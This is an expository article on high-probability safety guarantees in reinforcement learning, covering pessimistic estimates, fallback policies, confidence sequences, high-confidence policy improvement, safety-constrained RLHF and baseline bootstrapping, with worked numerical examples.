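# High-probability safety guarantees from pessimistic value estimates and fallback policies in reinforcement learning

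## What a uniform safety guarantee claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. Engineers use it to build game-playing systems and robot controllers and to fine-tune language models. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about damage, because the agent may have to cause the damage first. For example, a robot might learn that staircases are dangerous only by falling down one. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn under limits on harm. Some researchers in this field seek guarantees, which are theorems showing that, under stated assumptions, harm stays below a limit or performance stays above one with high probability.

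In many of these theorems, the agent judges actions by a pessimistic value estimate and hands control to a known safe policy when that estimate is too low. The claim that this combination "always" bounds harm is ambiguous, because "always" may refer to states, moments, rounds of learning or hypotheses about the environment. The probability attached to the theorem may also have little to do with the probability of an accident.

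### Policies, values and cost budgets

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

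The value function of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average from a given starting state:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward t steps away by γ^t, which keeps the infinite sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Chi and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same average when the first action is a, whatever π would have chosen, and π chooses every later action.

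To model safety, we add a second number, the cost c(s, a), and define its value functions in the same way. An expected-cost constraint requires a policy's average discounted cost to stay below a budget d. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts this among the most popular of the seven formulations it reviews. The survey attributes its appeal to cost having the same mathematical form as reward, which lets much of the existing theory carry over.

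### An example with two states

Suppose an agent is in state S, where it can stay indefinitely at zero cost. It can also take a risky action, which leads to state B with probability 0.005 and otherwise back to S. No action leads out of B, and each step there incurs a cost of 1. The discount factor is 0.99. The risky action may also earn some reward, which would give the agent a reason to take it.

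Being in B costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. One risky step, after which the agent stays put, therefore has an expected cost of

0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495.

The factor of 0.99 appears because the agent reaches B one step later. If the agent takes the risky action at every opportunity, its expected cost V from S satisfies V = 0.99 × (0.005 × 100 + 0.995 × V), which gives V = 0.495 / 0.01495, or about 33.1. The probability that the agent is still outside B after 100 risky steps is 0.995^100, or about 0.61.

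### Pessimism and fallback together

In practice the agent has to estimate the figure 0.005 from data. A pessimistic value estimate is, with high probability, no better than the true value, so it is an upper bound for costs and a lower bound for rewards. A fallback policy is a known policy that takes or keeps control when the agent cannot show that its learned policy is good enough. In the example, the fallback policy is to stay put.

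The simplest way to combine pessimistic estimates with a fallback policy is to use the fallback policy's Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the cost of taking action a once in state s and then following the fallback policy. Before each step, the learned policy proposes an action. If a pessimistic estimate of this cost is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy. In state S, the true cost of the risky action is 99 times the unknown probability of reaching B, so with a budget of 1, the agent can take that action only if its upper bound on the probability is below about 0.0101.

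Applied at every step, this rule can let the agent exceed its budget, because each test assumes that the agent will follow the fallback policy after one risky action. Suppose that the agent knows the probability exactly and has a budget of 0.5. One risky step has an expected cost of 0.495, so it passes the test. With probability 0.995 the agent then returns to S, where the same test gives the same result. The agent therefore keeps taking the risky action, at an expected cost of 33.1, about 66 times the budget.

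*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful version in its SOOPER algorithm. The agent adds the cost already incurred in the episode to the discounted pessimistic estimate, and switches to the fallback policy once the sum reaches d. This stops an agent that would use up its budget through a series of small costs. It would not stop the gamble in S, where the cost so far stays at zero as long as the agent is lucky, and the estimate, 0.99^t × 0.495, never reaches 0.5. The paper's theorem assumes smooth dynamics and Gaussian noise, which the two-state example does not strictly satisfy, but the example is still a reason to check how any such proof adds up repeated departures.

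### Over what the bound is uniform

A uniform guarantee holds simultaneously for every member of some range. Published theorems differ in the range they cover, so two guarantees that are both called uniform can differ in important ways.

Data usually leave a set of plausible models of the environment rather than a single one. If these models put the probability of reaching B anywhere between 0.002 and 0.01, the best guess may be 0.005, but a bound uniform over plausible models must use 0.01, which gives the risky step a cost of 0.99. Wendl and colleagues define their pessimistic cost in this way, as the largest cost that the fallback policy incurs under any model in the set. An exhaustive search of the set is impossible when the dynamics are complicated, so they compute an upper bound on this cost by running the fallback policy in the best-guess model and adding a penalty wherever that model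 is uncertain. Extending the guarantee from all plausible models to the real environment requires the further assumption that the real environment is in the set. A model is called calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this assumption holds everywhere.

A guarantee can also be uniform over states. Many theorems bound only the value averaged over a distribution of starting states, which can hide a high cost from a rare state. If an episode starts in B one time in a hundred and otherwise in S, staying put has an average cost of 1, although it costs 100 from B. Chi and colleagues state a stronger target, a policy whose value in every state is within ε of the best achievable there. This target is relative to what each state allows. The cost from B is at least 100 whatever the agent does, so no policy could keep to a budget of 1 from every state. This is why guarantees that cover all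 states usually compare the learned policy with the optimal or the fallback policy from the same state.

Within an episode, a uniform guarantee covers every time step. If each risky step is harmless with probability 0.995, the agent has a 39% chance of being in B after 100 steps and a less than 1% chance of having avoided it after 1,000. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) makes the general point for control systems with unbounded noise, where a safety condition may hold with high probability at each moment while the risk accumulates. Wachi and colleagues call the requirement for the whole episode a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any step. Holding the risk at each step to 0.0005, a tenth of the risk in the example, is enough to keep that probability below 5% over 100 steps.

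The last range is learning itself. The agent's policy changes from episode to episode, and a theorem about the final policy doesn't cover the earlier ones. The survey by Wachi and colleagues therefore separates algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that reach it only after convergence. Wendl and colleagues state their guarantee for every episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) trains controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and bounds the constraint violation across the first K policy updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the failure probability allowed for one update. For a total failure probability of 5% over 1,000 updates, δ̄ must be 0.00005. The required number of trial runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ̄. With the same 5% total, estimating an accident probability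 to within 0.01 takes about 88,000 runs for a single update and about 226,000 runs per update for 1,000 updates.

"Uniform" has yet another meaning in the theory of sample sizes. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) explains that a "uniform-PAC" algorithm limits the number of episodes in which its policy is more than ε short of optimal, for every accuracy level ε at once. Such an algorithm may still have very bad episodes, as long as there are few of them.

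### Average cost, actual trajectories and the meaning of 1 − δ

In the example, one risky step has a cost of 0 with probability 0.995 and 99 with probability 0.005, so its expected cost is 0.495. An expected-cost constraint with a budget of 0.5 permits this step, so satisfying the constraint does not guarantee that the agent avoids B.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this difference with a small experiment. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage must stay at or below 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is 5 in every episode. If only the average damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, which makes the average exactly 5. One in six episodes then has no damage, and about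 13% have more than twice the limit.

A per-step constraint requires the safety condition to hold at every time step of the actual trajectory, rather than only on average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats several problems of this type, with limits on accumulated cost, the states visited or the cost of each step, and takes no expectation over the safety constraint in any of them. These constraints are stricter, and Wachi and colleagues write that they usually lower the reward an agent can obtain.

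The two kinds of constraint are related but not equivalent. The probability of visiting an unsafe state at least once is at most the expected number of visits. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a joint chance constraint with a more conservative constraint on averages. Discounting weakens the link. An agent that enters B within the first 100 steps incurs a discounted cost of at least 100 × 0.99^100, or 36.6, so a policy with an average cost of at most 0.5 enters B that early with probability at most 1.4%. The same reasoning gives no useful bound for late accidents. A policy that stays put for a long time and then enters B at step 1,000 with certainty has a discounted cost of about 0.004, well within any of the budgets above.

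In the theorem of Wendl and colleagues, the constraint is on expected cost, and the phrase "with probability 1 − δ" refers to the accuracy of the learned model. δ is the probability that the model is not calibrated. The risk of an accident in a correctly modelled environment is part of the expected cost, and making δ smaller does not reduce it. Suppose that the agent knows the figure of 0.005 for certain, so that δ is zero, and takes one risky step in each of 1,000 episodes. Every episode satisfies the constraint with a budget of 0.5, but the chance that at least one of them ends in B is above 99%.

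Mestres and colleagues clearly separate the two layers of probability, which are not interchangeable. Their framework admits a constraint that the whole trajectory stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − ξ. The outer probability, 1 − Kδ̄, concerns the trial runs used for estimation. If the initial policy is safe, then unless the trial runs were misleading, which happens with probability at most Kδ̄, every one of the K updated policies has an accident probability of at most ξ plus a margin for estimation error. More runs shrink the margin, but only down to a floor set by any systematic bias in the estimates.

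### One event for all estimates

The outer probability comes from statistics, and three tools supply most of it. Hoeffding's inequality concerns the average of n independent observations, each between 0 and 1, with true mean μ. The probability that the observed average falls short of μ by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

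μ ≤ observed average + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The right-hand side is a pessimistic estimate of a cost or an accident rate. A two-sided interval replaces 1/δ with 2/δ. If the observations range from 0 to H, the margin is multiplied by H, which is why many pessimistic algorithms subtract penalties of order H/√n from their reward estimates.

Hoeffding's margin can require many trials. If an agent has seen the risky action lead to B in 0.5% of trials and needs an upper bound of 0.0101 to satisfy a budget of 1, it requires about 57,600 trials at δ = 0.05. Since B has no exit, these have to come from a simulator or from separate episodes. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread in the observations, but the spread is small for rare events. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls Hoeffding-style penalties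 overly pessimistic for this reason and recommends Bernstein-type penalties, which depend on the variance. With a known variance, Bernstein's inequality would reduce the number of trials to about 1,500.

Both inequalities concern one quantity that the analyst named before looking at the data. A learning agent instead picks the policy that seems best after looking at the data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, isolate the resulting error in the simplest case, a single state with several actions of unknown reward. Each action's estimated reward is unbiased, but the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error is large and positive, often one that was tried very few times. The choice and the error come from the same data, and Jin and colleagues call the connection between them a spurious correlation.

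Suppose an agent has 100 risky actions, each with a 5% chance of disaster, and tries each one 50 times. An action named in advance has only about an 8% chance of causing no disasters in its 50 tries. But the probability that at least one of the 100 actions causes none is above 99.9%, and an agent that looks for the safest action will find one. An interval that is valid for each action separately does not protect against this search.

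The remedy is to require all the intervals to hold at once. The second tool, the union bound (or Boole's inequality), states that the probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Each of M intervals is therefore allowed a failure probability of δ/M, and the margin becomes √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n ). The confidence event is that every interval used in the proof contains its true value, and it has probability at least 1 − δ. Given this event, the rest of the argument is deterministic. The estimates for all state-action pairs are within their margins, so the bound applies to any policy, however the agent selects it. Jin and colleagues define such an event over all states, actions and time steps, and their resulting bound holds from any starting state.

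Because M appears inside a logarithm and a square root, the intervals widen slowly as M grows. With δ = 0.05 and equal numbers of observations, intervals that hold jointly for 10,000 state-action pairs are 1.87 times as wide as an interval for one. The greater difficulties are that n may be very small for some pairs (the problem of coverage) and that M is infinite in continuous environments. Proofs for continuous environments need an assumption that relates neighbouring states. Wendl and colleagues, for instance, assume that the unknown dynamics belong to a known family of smooth functions and have a complexity below a known constant. If the constant is too low, the confidence event is no longer guaranteed to hold with the stated probability, and neither are the results that depend on it.

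An agent that keeps learning complicates the guarantee in two ways. First, its observations are not independent, because earlier results influence what it tries next. Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, handles this dependence by requiring only that each new error average out to zero given the past. Second, the agent recomputes its intervals after every observation and acts on them each time, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed before the data arrive, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) stresses. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) simulated 100,000 fair draws of +1 or −1 and tracked 95% intervals as the data came in. Over 10,000 repetitions, the share of runs in which a conventional interval had missed the true mean at least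 once rose past the nominal 5%.

The union bound offers a crude solution even when the number of steps has no limit. Allow the interval at step t a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)). These fractions add up to δ over all t from 1 to infinity, so with probability 1 − δ no interval ever fails, and the margin is √( ln(2t(t + 1)/δ) / 2t ). Howard and colleagues obtain a tighter confidence sequence, as statisticians call a series of intervals that is valid at all times together. Rescaled to observations between 0 and 1, one of their formulas is

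observed average ± 0.85 √( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / t ).

After 10,000 observations with δ = 0.05, the two-sided Hoeffding interval for a sample size fixed in advance has a margin of 0.014. For unlimited time, the margin is 0.033 with the crude version and 0.021 with the formula of Howard and colleagues. The interval from that formula is about one and a half times as wide as the fixed-sample interval, but its guarantee still holds if the agent stops, acts or changes its policy at any moment, for any reason, including reasons it found in the data.

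## Testing a new policy before it replaces the old one

The simplest use of a pessimistic estimate is to decide whether to replace an old policy with a new one. Suppose a company has a policy for choosing which advertisement each website visitor sees. It trains a new policy, uses existing records to compute a lower bound on the new policy's return, and switches only if the bound is high enough. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) turned this procedure into an algorithm with a guarantee in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*.

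The user chooses a required return ρ₋, typically an estimate of the old policy's expected return, and a failure probability δ. The algorithm outputs either a new policy or the message "no solution found", in which case the old policy stays in place as the fallback. The probability that it outputs a policy whose true expected return is below ρ₋ is at most δ.

### Estimating a return from another policy's records

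The records show what happened under the old policy, while the question concerns the new one. Importance sampling deals with this by reweighting the records. Let τ be the record of one episode of T steps, and let R(τ) be its discounted return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The importance-weighted return is

X = R(τ) × [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_old(a_T | s_T)].

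X is the return of an episode from the old policy, multiplied by the ratio of the episode's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often therefore count for more, and the average of X over the old policy's episodes equals the new policy's expected return. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which do not. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the method needs no model of the environment. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the old one never takes, the estimate is too low on average, but a lower bound based on it remains valid.

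However, the weights can be enormous. In a companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) generated 100,000 episodes of 20 steps in a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The average of X was 0.191 and the largest value was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible value, so the 95% lower bound was −5,831,000, even though the quantity being estimated cannot be negative.

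Their solution is to cap each observation at some number c. Capping can only reduce the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. If Ȳ is the average of the n capped observations and V is their sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected return ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

A low cap c discards too much of the mean, while a high cap inflates the last term of the bound. The algorithm chooses c using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest. In the mountain-car example, the best cap was around 100, which raised the lower bound to 0.154.

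Thomas and colleagues also tried two tighter bounds, one from Student's t-test and one from the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. Both rely on approximations, and they call an algorithm that uses them "semi-safe". They simulated a distribution with a long upper tail and allowed an error rate of 5%. The capped bound never failed in 100,000 trials, so it was much more cautious than necessary, while the bootstrap bound failed about 5% of the time.

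### Choosing and testing on separate data

A bound that is valid for one policy is not guaranteed to hold for a policy selected by searching through many candidates on the same data, as with the 100 risky actions in the previous section. A union bound could correct for a short list of candidates, but not for the infinitely many versions of a policy with continuous parameters.

Thomas and colleagues split the data. Their algorithm uses one fifth of the episodes to choose a single candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. Because the candidate is fixed before the test data are used, a bound for one policy is enough, however many policies were compared in the search.

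The search is also pessimistic. It uses the first part of the data to predict the lower bound that the test will produce for each policy, and looks for the highest estimated return among the policies predicted to pass. With few episodes, the search tends to overfit, and the candidate then fails the test. Restricting the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one reduces this problem. In mountain car, the capped bound allowed an improvement after 900 episodes, or after 400 with the mixtures.

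Holding back most of the data for testing leaves less for choosing a policy, a loss that later work tries to avoid. *SNPL* (2025) relies on algorithmic stability, which roughly means that changing one record barely affects which policy the algorithm chooses. The choice then carries little information about any particular record, so the same data can be used both to choose a policy and to test it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) keeps the split but lets the learned policy abstain in some cases and leave the decision to the baseline policy. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, its rate of wrongly approving a policy stayed at or below 5%.

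### Long episodes

Multiplying the ratios makes the method fragile over long episodes. Suppose the old policy takes each of two actions with probability 0.5, while the new one takes the first action with probability 0.9. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 for the first action or 0.2 for the second. After 20 steps, an episode with ten of each action has a weight of about 0.00004, and an episode with only the first action has a weight of about 127,000.

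The weight has a mean of exactly 1, but its variance over T steps is 1.64^T − 1, which is 0.64 for one step, about 140 for 10 steps and about 19,800 for 20 steps. If every episode had a return of 1, estimating that return with a standard error of 0.1 would take 64 episodes of one step, about 14,000 episodes of 10 steps or almost 2 million episodes of 20 steps.

Some variants of importance sampling use smaller weights, but they do not remove the problem in general. Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect it. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of this method can still grow as 2^T. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found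 that the per-decision method does not always have lower variance than ordinary importance sampling, although under some conditions it reduces the growth in variance from exponential to polynomial.

Keeping the new policy close to the old one helps most. If the new policy takes the first action with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, the variance of the weight is only 1.7 after 100 steps, though it reaches about 21,000 after 1,000. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) make this closeness adjustable. They cap the new policy's probability of each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. They start with a small β and raise it until a cautious, reweighted estimate of the risk reaches the user's limit α. The result is a compromise between the two policies, whereas the test of Thomas and colleagues only accepts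 or rejects the new policy.

The guarantee is weaker, however, because it bounds the risk averaged over possible data sets, up to a term for the instability of β. With α = 0.05, an average guarantee would permit a policy that always causes harm in 5% of data sets and never in the rest.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) also notes that importance sampling fails over long horizons, and its method instead changes the old policy state by state.

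### What a passed test guarantees

The test bounds only the average return over the usual distribution of starting states, so a new policy can pass even if it is disastrous from a rare starting state. The test also doesn't limit harm at any particular time step, and it assumes that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because this assumption fails.

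δ bounds the probability that the algorithm approves a bad policy, which is different from the probability that an approved policy is bad. Suppose the search proposes 1,000 candidates over many projects, and only 20 are good enough. With δ = 0.05, the tests could approve an average of 49 of the 980 bad policies, so most approved policies could be bad even if all 20 good ones passed.

Repeating the test can raise the chance of a failure. Thomas and colleagues propose an incremental algorithm, Daedalus, which runs each approved policy, collects new data and tests again. Each round has a failure probability of at most δ. The original paper put the probability of at least one failure in k rounds at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees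 anything. The experiments used a variant that also reuses old test data, and the proof covers this variant only until the policy first changes. The variant's error rate was zero in two of the three test problems and below 0.6% in the third, mountain car.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, extend the guarantee to an unlimited sequence of tests. Their method, Dejavu, trains candidate policies in a simulator and tests them on records from the policy currently in use. In its simplest form, test number t gets a 1/(t(t + 1)) share of the total failure probability, the same division used in the previous section to keep the crude confidence intervals valid for unlimited time. In the full method, if a test succeeds, its share passes to later tests. Within each test, a confidence sequence lets the user check the result as data arrive. A poor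 simulator makes candidates harder to approve but does not weaken the guarantee.

Dejavu computes an upper bound on cost, but capping the weights lowers the estimated cost, which can make a policy look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess therefore have to assume that the weights never exceed a known cap. The lower bound on reward needs no such assumption, because underestimating reward is safe. Users can partly check the assumption, because the average capped weight should be 1 and falls below 1 if the cap is too low.

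### The same test for language models

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a reward model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Safe RLHF adds a cost model trained on judgments of which response is more harmful, and requires the average cost to be at most zero. But Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets this requirement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a guarantee by splitting the prompts into a training part and a test part.

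The method needs no importance sampling. It treats a whole response as a single action, and the candidate model can answer the test prompts itself before any user sees it. The cost model then scores the answers. During training, the candidate has to satisfy a pessimistic constraint,

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n. Here B is the batch size, n is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_n are the 1 − δ quantiles of Student's t-distribution for samples of those sizes. Chittepu and colleagues found the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The final test uses the smaller margin t_n/√n, which is about 0.02 standard deviations for their 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1. With a batch of 128 responses, K would be about 0.5. Training therefore aims well inside the limit so that the candidate is likely to pass, but the guarantee comes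 from the test alone.

The theorem holds because the algorithm can output an unsafe model only if the true average cost is above τ while its upper confidence bound is at or below τ, which happens with probability at most δ. The t-test requires the average of the test scores to be normally distributed, a reasonable approximation for 4,000 prompts. The theorem also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, so it does not cover users who learn to rephrase harmful requests.

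"No solution found" counts as safe by definition. This makes sense in the original setting, where the new policy is judged against the old policy's return. But here the developer may go back to a base model that nobody has shown to satisfy the cost limit.

The experiments provide little evidence about the test itself. Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with τ = 0, and it never returned an unsafe model. But every candidate passed, so the test never had to reject one. Even if the runs were independent, 30 successes would only rule out failure rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just below the permitted 10%. In a separate experiment, they ran Llama3.2-3B once at each of five limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. When another language model judged the harmlessness of responses to 100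 prompts, HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF on 46, lost on 29 and tied on 25.

The largest weakness is the cost model. Both the guarantee and the measured failure rate define safety by its scores, so an error in the model affects both equally. The scores have no natural zero. The model learns from comparisons, and its predicted probability that response A is more harmful than response B depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave these predictions unchanged but could make a safe language model count as unsafe. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms to raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives examples of harmless responses that Safe RLHF's cost model scores as unsafe even with these terms.

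In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) present an algorithm that learns from human preferences. With probability at least 1 − δ, it does not return a policy that is worse than the initial one under the true reward, even though it never observes that reward. They tested it on simulated control tasks rather than language models.

A constraint on average cost also lets safe responses offset unsafe ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues call "safety compensation" (*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, 2025). If 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, and the model passes with τ = 0. Peng and colleagues replace the average with a constraint on every prompt, which their training method enforces through penalties.

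Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, keep a statistical test but apply it to the worst responses. They compared 24 combinations of model, system prompt and sampling settings, whose responses a jury of three language models scored from 0 to 100. The combination with the highest average (82.4) ranked 18th by 10th percentile (49.6). StepCOPS uses one set of prompts to propose a minimum for each combination's 10th percentile and a fresh set to test them, with a correction for testing 24 at once. It then picks the combination with the highest confirmed minimum, or none if all are too low. Compared with choosing by average score, this raised the 10th percentile by 15.5 points and lowered the average by 3.8. Shihab and colleagues state that the guarantee covers the jury's scores, not human safety.

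## Keeping the old policy's choices where data are scarce

A test of a whole policy accepts or rejects all its decisions together, so it may reject a new policy that improves ninety well-documented decisions but makes risky changes to ten with little data. An alternative is to keep the ninety improvements and leave the other ten decisions as they were. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes developed this idea in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB). The learner uses a fixed set of records collected by the old policy, called the baseline, and cannot try anything in the real environment. It also needs the baseline's probability of taking each action in each state.

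### Which choices may change

SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records and treats pairs with fewer than N∧ visits as rare, where N∧ is a threshold that the user picks. It then builds a model of the environment from the observed frequencies and average rewards, and improves the policy inside this model in rounds. In each round, it estimates the value of every action under the current policy. In each state, it then gives the rare actions the same probabilities as the baseline does, and assigns all the remaining probability to the well-visited action with the highest estimated value.

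Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such round for a state with four actions. They compare SPIBB with a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough visits? | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

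Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but that estimate is based on too few visits, so neither algorithm raises the probability of choosing it. SPIBB also keeps action 1, which has the lowest estimate. The variant drops action 1 and did better in most of the experiments, but it has no safety theorem.

SPIBB is pessimistic in how it restricts the policy, while its value estimates are plain best guesses. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) divides the field's algorithms into those that restrict the policy, like SPIBB, and those that subtract an uncertainty penalty from the values.

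### The theorem and its error term

Let ρ(π) be the true expected discounted return of policy π from the starting state, and let ρ̂(π) be its return in the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(SPIBB policy) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ) − [ ρ̂(SPIBB policy) − ρ̂(baseline) ].

Here V_max is an upper bound on the size of the return, |X| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. (The main text prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the derivation in the appendix has it inside.) The first part of ζ, the concentration term, allows for estimation error and shrinks as the threshold rises. The part in square brackets is the improvement the model predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the permitted policies. If the predicted improvement is larger than the concentration term, ζ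 is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose first that every pair has at least N∧ visits. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the model is accurate everywhere, and the predicted return of any permitted policy differs from its true return by at most 2V_max/(1 − γ) times the square root in ζ. Applying this bound to both the learned policy and the baseline gives the factor of 4.

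The accuracy argument fails for rare pairs, because the model can be badly wrong about them. The proof therefore treats the baseline's rare choices as part of the environment. It replaces each well-visited action with a longer manoeuvre, which consists of taking the action and then following the baseline through any rare actions until the next free choice. The baseline collected the records, so they contain at least N∧ examples of each manoeuvre, including any rare actions that followed. The learned policy and the baseline differ only in how they choose among these manoeuvres, so the accuracy argument applies again.

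The theorem compares the two policies only from the starting state, but Scholl and colleagues restate the bound for every state. This extension is plausible because the proof bounds the estimation error for every pair above the threshold. The difference matters for safety because, with returns between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.1 from the starting state would let a policy lose its entire return in a state that it reaches one time in ten.

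### How many visits the theorem needs

The first experiment in the SPIBB paper uses a grid of 25 cells with 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a single reward of 1 at the goal, so V_max is 1. The baseline has a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Suppose that we want a concentration term of 0.1, half of this gap, with δ = 0.05. The logarithm is

ln(2 × 25 × 4 / 0.05) + 25 ln 2 = 8.3 + 17.3 = 25.6,

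and the factor in front of the square root is 4/0.05 = 80. Solving 80 × √(51.2/N∧) = 0.1 gives N∧ ≈ 32.8 million visits for each pair. To free all 100 pairs, the records would have to contain at least 3.28 billion steps, and more if the baseline prefers some actions to others.

About two thirds of the logarithm comes from the factor 2^|X|. This factor appears because the proof needs the whole distribution over next states to be accurate, so it takes a union bound over every set of possible next states. The square root increases the required number of visits more, since each extra decimal digit of precision in the concentration term multiplies that number by 100.

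In their experiments, Laroche and colleagues used far lower thresholds. With N∧ = 20, the concentration term is 128, but no return in the grid can exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for these runs. The evidence for safety at such thresholds is empirical, and it is fairly strong for the settings tested. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets, trained a policy on each and looked at the average return of the worst 1%. SPIBB's worst policies were about as good as the baseline or better, except in a few settings with a low threshold and only 10 recorded episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the estimated model sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large data sets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that they appear only once or twice in the data, and a lucky outcome then makes them look better than they are.

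Two further experiments tested SPIBB outside the theorem's scope. When a random policy collected the data instead of the baseline, SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the data held at most 20 episodes. In a simulated helicopter task with continuous positions, where exactly the same state is rarely visited twice, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contain. A neural network trained this way improved on the baseline's average return, and with thresholds of 8 or higher it also improved the average of the worst 10% of runs. Without SPIBB's restriction, the same network performed worse than the baseline.

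### Soft-SPIBB and improvement in every state

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, define improvement state by state: a policy improves on the baseline if its value is at least as high in every state. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, also replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with an error budget ε for each state x:

Σ_a e(x, a) × | π(a | x) − π_b(a | x) | ≤ ε.

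Here π_b is the baseline and e(x, a) is the uncertainty about action a, which is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of visits. The policy can move a lot of probability between two actions with many visits, but only a little towards an action with few.

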